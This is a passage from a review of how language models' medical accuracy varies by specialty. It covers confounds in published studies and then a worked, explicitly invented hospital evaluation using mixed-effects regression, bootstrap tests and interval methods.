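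Some reviews pool studies from one specialty, but comparing their averages is not a reliable way to rank specialties. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* gives an average of 63.7% for dentistry, and *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* gives 76.2% for cancer care. The dental studies tested exam answers, while in the cancer studies experienced clinicians graded advice on various scales. The dental review also estimates that a new study's result could fall anywhere from 30% to 92%, a range far wider than the 12.5-point gap between the two averages.

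Study design can distort comparisons between specialties. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review, reports a pooled diagnostic accuracy of 56% for GPT-4 and 65% for the older GPT-3.5. This is more likely because researchers gave GPT-4 harder cases than because it is worse at diagnosing eye disease. A specialty could likewise look weak because its researchers chose harder cases than those in other specialties.

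*Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* attributes 89% of the variation between studies of whole licensing exams to the model, the exam and the language. Anyone who compares specialties without accounting for these three factors could therefore mistake the effect of any of them for a specialty effect.

### Do models lack text about some specialties?

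Several of the medical professionals whom Mingole and colleagues interviewed thought models did better in well-researched fields. One expected poorer answers in rheumatology, allergy and immunology, and dermatology. o3's French results give little support for that prediction, because the model scored above its overall average in dermatology and rheumatology and below it only in immunology.

Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, gave open models extra training on S-MedQA, a set of exam questions labelled by specialty, using questions from a single specialty each time. If a lack of specialty material were the problem, extra cardiology training should help most in cardiology. But for the model Mistral-v0.2, the version trained on infectious diseases scored highest on cardiology questions, at 55.4%. The version trained on cardiology scored 51.8%, about the same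 as before the extra training.

In each of the six specialties, a version trained on a different specialty scored highest. This would happen about a third of the time if the choice of training specialty made no difference ((5/6)⁶ = 0.33), so the averages are more informative. The six versions averaged 48.7% on their own specialties and 48.6% on the others.

Each specialty's test set had only 74 to 102 questions, so a benefit of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The extra training was also small compared with a model's original training, from which it probably gets most of its medical knowledge. A specialty could still be weak because the original training included too little text about it. The experiment does suggest that just adding a batch of exam questions from a weak specialty is unlikely to fix it.

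Some evidence from psychiatry points the other way. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) reports that MIND, a psychiatry model, got higher ratings than ChatGPT and OpenEvidence on accuracy, safety and four other measures. The comparison excluded 12 of the 50 questions for all three systems because MIND had no answer to them. MIND's answers were nearly twice as long as ChatGPT's, and Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians tend to prefer longer answers. But OpenEvidence's answers were as long as MIND's, so length doesn't explain MIND's lead over it.

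### Images, rare diseases and disputed treatments

Mingole and colleagues suggested that models did poorly in dermatology because a text description can't replace looking at the skin. Takita and colleagues suggested that models did well in it because AI is good at recognising visual patterns. Because the visual nature of dermatology has been used to explain both results, that explanation needs a more specific prediction. Takita and colleagues' version also fits the evidence poorly, since two of the four dermatology studies used only GPT-3.5, which cannot read images.

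A more precise hypothesis is that models do badly when the answer depends on something they cannot see or read correctly, and do well when the text already describes it. The evidence fits this fairly well. French exam questions described the rash in words, and o3 did well on them. In the ophthalmology review, pooled accuracy was 41% for tasks with images and 62% for text alone, although different studies contributed to each figure. MOOVE's ECG results are also consistent with the hypothesis.

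On Medscape, however, images made little difference. Jung and colleagues report that o1 correctly answered 93.9% of the questions with images, and their totals imply 95.1% for those without. Medscape's text includes the history and examination findings, so the image may often add little. Accuracy seems to depend on whether a model has to get essential information from the image, which varies within specialties as well as between them.

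The team attributed neurology's low ratings at Penn State to rare conditions. But genetics was o3's best subject in the French results, which suggests that rarity isn't a general problem, since many inherited diseases are rare. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Dermatological Diagnosis* also describes generative AI as particularly effective for rare and complex diseases. None of these results compares rare and common conditions within neurology, which would be a fair test of the team's explanation.

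Complicated cases are a better-supported explanation than rare ones. Elhassan and colleagues' complexity index measures how often each specialty's prompts had several constraints, lacked context, needed several steps or required interpretation. Among the ten specialties with both this index and a harmlessness score, those with more complicated prompts tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.77. Intensive care had the highest index and the lowest score, while endocrinology had the lowest index and the highest score. This correlation doesn't prove that complexity caused the failures, because it covers only ten specialties and many of the complicated ones also had longer prompts.

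Another possible explanation is that doctors in some fields disagree about what good care is. If so, a model should score lower against one expert's list than on exam questions with a settled answer. Psychiatry partly fits this pattern, with scores of 61.5% on the consultation templates, 89.3% on the Peruvian exams and 97.3% for o1 on Medscape, but the French exam is an exception. McCoy and colleagues explain the template results differently, suggesting that models do worse in fields that rely on a patient's story, such as psychiatry and pain medicine.

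Disagreement about care should also make treatment questions harder than diagnosis questions, but the results are mixed. In the Swiss study, the models got 70% of treatment questions and 81% of diagnosis questions right, while on Medscape, o1 did slightly better on treatment (94.8%) than on diagnosis (92.6%). Some of the errors in the Swiss study had more to do with local or outdated rules than with medicine. One question relied on a vaccination schedule that Switzerland had since changed, and another assumed that a family doctor could see a child the same day.

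### Are some raters stricter?

If internists judge answers in their own field more harshly, internal medicine should score low in physicians' ratings but about average on tests with an answer key. Internal medicine had a low median rating at Penn State, but o1 scored within a point of its overall average on Medscape's internal medicine questions, and GPT-4 scored above its average on internal diseases in the Polish exam. These results roughly fit the explanation, but they are only weak support because the low median could also be due to chance or to different questions.

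The Penn State panel had no dermatologist or neurologist, so specialists being stricter about their own field cannot explain the low ratings for dermatology and neurology. Internal medicine was also sixth of 15 specialties on MOOVE, where clinicians did the rating.

Larger studies can have the same problem if they match raters to questions. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) assigned questions to physicians by specialty and had exactly one physician rate the answers to each question. This is a sensible way to get expert opinions and compare four chatbots fairly on the same question. But because different physicians rate different specialties, a gap between specialties could again reflect differences between the raters.

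## A complete test for differences by specialty and question length

A researcher can avoid most of the problems in these studies by deciding on the design before collecting any answers. The example below follows one such test from start to finish, using invented data. A hospital wants its clinicians to use model A and is considering model B as an alternative. It has 600 base scenarios in five specialties, and each scenario has a short and a long version. Both models answer each version twice, and eight physicians rate the answers.

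### The question and the smallest gap that matters

The hospital asks whether model A's failure rate differs enough between specialties to justify restricting its use. It sets the smallest gap that matters at 10 percentage points and records this in an analysis plan.

The hospital also has to specify in its plan whether the failure rate applies only to the fixed test questions or to the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, makes this distinction for accuracy. The hospital needs the rate for the wider population because its clinicians will ask new questions. The intervals for that rate are wider because they have to allow for the choice of scenarios.

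By the earlier calculation for NOHARM, distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate requires 199 independent cases per specialty. In this test, each model answers each scenario four times. If the correlation ρ between answers to the same scenario is 0.5 in a pilot, the four answers provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, so each specialty needs about 125 scenarios.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) supports relying on a pilot to estimate ρ. On a school mathematics test, scores varied much more between samples of 100 problems when the problems came from 10 templates than when they came from 100. A pilot on 15 other questions predicted a 3.49-fold increase in the standard deviation, close to the measured 3.52-fold. Single pilots were less accurate, with errors from −13% to +16%.

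The hospital finds 200 suitable scenarios in cardiology, 150 in neurology and 125 in dermatology, but only 75 in obstetrics and 50 in allergy. The power to detect a 10-point gap between cardiology and allergy is therefore about 60%, which the hospital states in the plan.

### Labels, versions and raters

Two physicians assign each scenario to a specialty before any model answers it, so the answers cannot influence the labels. They agree on 540 of the 600 scenarios, or 90%. They would agree on about 24% by chance, so they achieve 87% of the possible improvement over chance. This measure is called Cohen's kappa. A third physician settles the other 60, and the hospital later repeats the analysis without those 60 scenarios.

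The long version of each scenario has about four times as many words as the short one. Short versions have 20 to 80 words and long ones 80 to 320, with similar ranges in every specialty. The extra text is the kind of detail clinicians include in practice, and it doesn't change the right answer.

The hospital runs each version only twice because each additional run reduces the variance in the average score by less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from 0 to 100%. Compared with a single run, two runs remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier scores, so the hospital uses the temperature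 its clinicians will use.

Two models, two versions and two runs produce eight answers per scenario. Each of the eight physicians rates one of these answers, assigned at random, so every physician scores all 600 scenarios without seeing the same one twice. A strict rater therefore affects all specialties equally. Since nobody can be an expert in all five fields, a specialist writes a reference answer for each scenario. To measure agreement between raters, a random quarter of the answers get a second rating, which is excluded from the main analysis.

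A language model could do the grading more cheaply, but running statistical tests on its raw scores is risky. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated biased graders and found many false positives. On rating scales, the problem was often worst when the grader's measured agreement with people was 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers usually find reassuring. Arawjo recommends having people rate a random subset, estimating the grader's error from it, and correcting every result. A comparison of specialties would need a separate subset for each one, because the grader may be too lenient in one field and too harsh in another.

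### The constructed results

These are model A's failure rates. Some scenarios require one decision, such as whether to stop a drug, and others require a full management plan.

| Specialty | Base scenarios (full plans) | Short | Long | One decision | Full plan | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 200 (50) | 8% | 12% | 8% | 16% | 10% |
| Neurology | 150 (75) | 14% | 26% | 15% | 25% | 20% |
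| Dermatology | 125 (25) | 10% | 14% | 10.5% | 18% | 12% |
| Obstetrics | 75 (15) | 10% | 14% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Allergy | 50 (15) | 14% | 18% | 14.3% | 20% | 16% |
| All | 600 (180) | 10.7% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 13.7% |

Neurology has twice cardiology's failure rate, but half of neurology's scenarios ask for a full plan, compared with a quarter of cardiology's. The constructed data exist only as totals, so the estimates below are approximated from this table. With the 2,400 individual answers, software would fit the regression directly.

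### The regression, term by term

The regression predicts the log odds that an answer is correct:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + sⱼ + f(x) + γg + bᵢ + rₖ

- **β₀** is the overall level, the log odds for a typical scenario in an average specialty.
- **sⱼ** is the effect of specialty j. The regression treats the five effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, the specialties don't differ. Estimating τ also produces partial pooling, as in the French exam example.
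- **f(x)** is a smooth function of x, the logarithm of the word count, such as a restricted cubic spline.
- **γg** is the effect of format. The value of g is 1 for a full plan and 0 for a single decision.
- **bᵢ** is the effect of base scenario i, which is positive for an easy case and negative for a hard one. All four of model A's answers to a scenario share it.
- **rₖ** is the effect of rater k, which is negative for a strict one.

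The scenario and rater effects also come from normal distributions, each with its own standard deviation. Statisticians call them crossed because every rater scores every scenario. In lme4, a free package for the statistics program R, the whole model takes one line:

`glmer(correct ~ ns(log(words), 3) + plan + (1|specialty) + (1|scenario) + (1|rater), family = binomial)`

The statistical model doesn't need a separate term for repeated runs if they differ only by chance. If two runs of the same version agree more often than the statistical model predicts, the researcher should add an effect for each version.

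Leaving out the scenario effect would greatly overstate the evidence that specialties differ. If we treated all 2,400 answers as independent, a test for differences between the specialties' overall rates would give a p-value of about 0.000002. Allowing for the four answers per scenario raises it to 0.014. Miller found that ignoring such grouping made standard errors up to three times too small on real tests.

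Analysing both models together requires adding an effect for the model, one for each combination of specialty and model, and one for each combination of scenario and model. The last allows for scenarios that are hard for one model and easy for the other. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports an analysis of several models that had an effect for the subject but none for the question. Adding the question effect lowered the standard error of a difference between models from 1.57 points to 1.30.

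In the constructed data, model B fails on 15.9% of all answers but on only 13% of allergy answers, 3 points below model A's failure rate in allergy. The standard error of that difference is about 3.7 points, assuming a correlation of 0.35 between the two models' answers to the same scenario, so the hospital has no good reason to choose model B for its allergy clinic.

### Testing whether specialty matters

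The null hypothesis is that τ = 0. To test it, a researcher fits the regression with and without the specialty effect and compares the log likelihoods, which measure how well each version fits the data. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the increase in log likelihood from including the effect.

The usual chi-square table doesn't apply to this statistic. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so when the specialties are truly alike, the best estimate of τ is often exactly zero, which makes the statistic zero too. Textbooks suggest using a half-and-half mixture of two chi-square distributions instead. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Permutation-based variance component test in generalized linear mixed model*, simulated yes-or-no data with no true effect and tested at the 5% level. The mixture gave false positives only 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 4% to 5.5% for shuffling,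 so the mixture would miss too many real differences.

A parametric bootstrap works out the correct distribution by simulation:

1. Fit the regression without the specialty effect.
2. Use it to simulate a new result for every answer, with newly drawn scenario and rater effects.
3. Fit both regressions to the simulated results and calculate the statistic.
4. Repeat this 999 times. The p-value is the share of statistics at least as large as the real one, counting the real one among the 1,000.

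The alternative is to shuffle the specialty labels, a method that *A Note on Permutation Tests for Variance Components* (Fitzmaurice, Lipsitz and Ibrahim, 2007) proposed for grouped data. The labels must move between whole scenarios, so that all answers to a scenario stay together. A simple shuffle would break the link between neurology and full plans, and Zeng and colleagues point out that their version assumes no such link. The hospital can preserve the link by shuffling the labels separately among single decisions and among full plans.

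Adding the format term raises the p-value for specialty from about 0.014 to about 0.12 and lowers the estimate of τ from about 0.65 to about 0.4. The hospital has good evidence that model A fails more often on some specialties' questions than on others', but much weaker evidence that it would still do so if every specialty asked for the same share of full plans.

The estimate of τ can be zero even when the specialties differ. Mandujano Reyes fitted a similar model to simulated data with weak but real grouping, and the software estimated the variance as zero. This is known in R as a singular fit, and a report should mention it.

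### Turning τ into percentage points

A clinician can learn very little from a τ of 0.4 on the log-odds scale. The obvious conversion is to add 0.4 to β₀ (about 3.8 here), subtract 0.4 from β₀, and turn both results into failure rates. This gives 1.5% and 3.2%, far below any rate in the table.

The conversion is wrong because β₀ describes a typical scenario, where model A rarely fails, and most of its failures come from a minority of hard cases. The correct method is to draw many scenario and rater effects, add each to β₀ + τ, convert every result to a failure rate and average the rates, then repeat this for β₀ − τ. If the scenario and rater effects together have a standard deviation of 3, which roughly matches a ρ of 0.5, the average rates are 11.4% and 16.4%. About two-thirds of specialties would fall between them.

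This range is very uncertain because it comes from only five specialties. The 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 1.4. At the upper end, two-thirds of specialties would fall between 7% and 25%. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated ratings, reports a similarly uncertain estimate of the variance between three models, 0.077 with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. To estimate τ more precisely, the hospital would need to test more specialties, since extra cardiology scenarios would hardly help.

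The hospital can still compare two specialties directly. When both have the same share of full plans, neurology's failure rate is 7.6 points higher than cardiology's (95% interval 1.5 to 13.7). The smallest gap that matters to the hospital, 10 points, is well within that interval.

### Does length matter more in some specialties?

Model A's failure rate is 6 percentage points higher on the long versions of the questions than on the short ones, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 8 points. Both versions of each question describe the same case, so harder cases cannot explain the gap.

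To test whether the effect of length varies by specialty, the researcher gives each specialty its own slope by adding a term tⱼx to the regression. The slopes come from a normal distribution, and the bootstrap tests whether its standard deviation is zero. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of language models across 54 languages, also treats such interactions as random draws. Estimating each one separately would give unstable results where data are sparse.

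In the constructed data, length adds 12 percentage points to the failure rate in neurology and 4 points in each of the other specialties. The strength of the evidence for this interaction depends on the scale. The p-value for differences between specialties in the effect of length is about 0.04 in percentage points, but about 0.33 in log odds, the scale the regression uses. The odds of failure rise 2.2-fold in neurology and 1.6-fold in cardiology, and these ratios are much closer together than 12 points and 4 points. Neurology starts from a higher failure rate, so a similar change in the odds adds more failures.

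The hospital should choose the scale in its plan. Percentage points suit its decision better because they show how many extra bad answers neurologists would get per 100 long questions. Even then, 0.04 is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that a short and a long version agree as often as two runs of the same version, and they would probably agree less.

### Where the guidance disagrees

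Miller recommends ordinary standard errors based on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many tests are too small for this. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They also argue that each part of a test needs its own interval, based on its own size, so the interval for the hospital's allergy clinic should be based on that clinic's 50 scenarios, not the hospital's 600. For single proportions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

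A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. It can then give the probability that neurology's failure rate exceeds cardiology's by 10 points, which a p-value cannot. Bowyer and colleagues found that for grouped questions, only a Bayesian method gave reliable intervals in small tests. However, they simulated their data from the same priors that the method used, which favours it. When they tried other priors, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the standard method's.

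Newer work is more favorable to classical methods. Arawjo compared intervals for two models answering the same questions, scored right or wrong, and found that a classical interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian one. For paired ratings on a scale, however, Arawjo recommends a Bayesian interval. For grouped questions, Qiu widened ordinary intervals using an estimate of ρ from a pilot. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the more concentrated mathematics samples, while intervals from resampling whole groups contained it only 85% of the time when there were ten templates. Wilson intervals based on the effective sample size seem good enough for the hospital's rates by specialty.

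The case for a Bayesian fit is stronger for the full regression. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends multilevel models of this kind with priors on every term. A standard classical fit estimates each specialty's effect as if τ were exactly 0.4, whereas a Bayesian fit accounts for the uncertainty about τ, which is large with five specialties.

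The prior for τ then matters a great deal. One worked example in *HiBayES* uses a prior that puts 95% of the probability for the standard deviation between domains below 0.2. This did little harm because each domain had more than a thousand items. If the hospital copied this prior, it would be assuming before seeing any data that τ is very likely less than half the estimate of 0.4. It should use a wider prior, repeat the fit with a different one, and publish both results.

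Luettgau and colleagues' rule for comparing groups is harder to defend. They call two results different if their intervals don't overlap and equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. In the constructed data, the interval is 9.6% to 25.6% for allergy and 15.4% to 25.5% for neurology. The two would count as equivalent under this rule, but only because allergy has so few scenarios that its interval is wide enough to contain neurology's. The interval for the difference runs from 5.5 points in one direction to 13.5 in the other, so a gap of more than 10 points remains possible.

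*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also requires that intervals not overlap, but this test is too strict. Two equally precise 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. A researcher should instead calculate an interval for the difference itself.

The guidance also differs on whether to correct for multiple comparisons. Mandujano Reyes recommends an omnibus test followed by a Holm or Bonferroni correction. In simulations of four equally good models, uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. Luettgau and colleagues say a multilevel model needs no correction because it estimates all the effects at once.

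Both approaches make the hospital more cautious about the gap between neurology and cardiology. Holm's correction for ten pairs raises the gap's format-adjusted p-value from 0.014 to 0.14. Partial pooling shrinks the gap from 7.6 points to 4.3. Holm's method limits false alarms even if τ is estimated badly, while the pooled estimates depend on τ.

### What to publish for each specialty

Miller recommends printing the number of questions and the number of groups beside every score. For a comparison of specialties, the number of base scenarios matters most:

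| Specialty | Base scenarios | Failure rate (95% interval) | Scenarios with a severe failure (95% interval for the rate) | Rate with the same format mix | Same mix, after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 200 | 10.0% (7.2–13.8%) | 4 (0.8–5.0%) | 10.4% | 11.9% |
| Neurology | 150 | 20.0% (15.4–25.5%) | 9 (3.2–11.0%) | 18.0% | 16.2% |
| Dermatology | 125 | 12.0% (8.2–17.2%) | 1 (0.1–4.4%) | 12.8% | 13.3% |
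| Obstetrics | 75 | 12.0% (7.3–19.0%) | 3 (1.4–11.1%) | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Allergy | 50 | 16.0% (9.6–25.6%) | 0 (0.0–7.1%) | 16.0% | 14.5% |

The severe-failure column counts a scenario once if one or more of model A's four answers were severely wrong. Allergy has no severe failures and cardiology has four, but the upper limit on the severe-failure rate is higher for allergy. Obstetrics has the same overall failure rate as dermatology, but its severe-failure rate could be as high as 11%. The hospital should test more obstetric cases before relying on the model in obstetrics.

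As with the MOOVE ratings, a neurologist deciding whether to use model A needs the unadjusted rate, which is 20.0%. The last two columns are for comparing specialties, so they use the overall mix, in which 30% of scenarios ask for a full plan.

The hospital should also publish the result for every answer, with its scenario, specialty, word count, format, run and an anonymous code for the rater. Other clinics could then recalculate the failure rate for their own mix of questions, and researchers could check whether the 60 scenarios with disputed labels affect the result.
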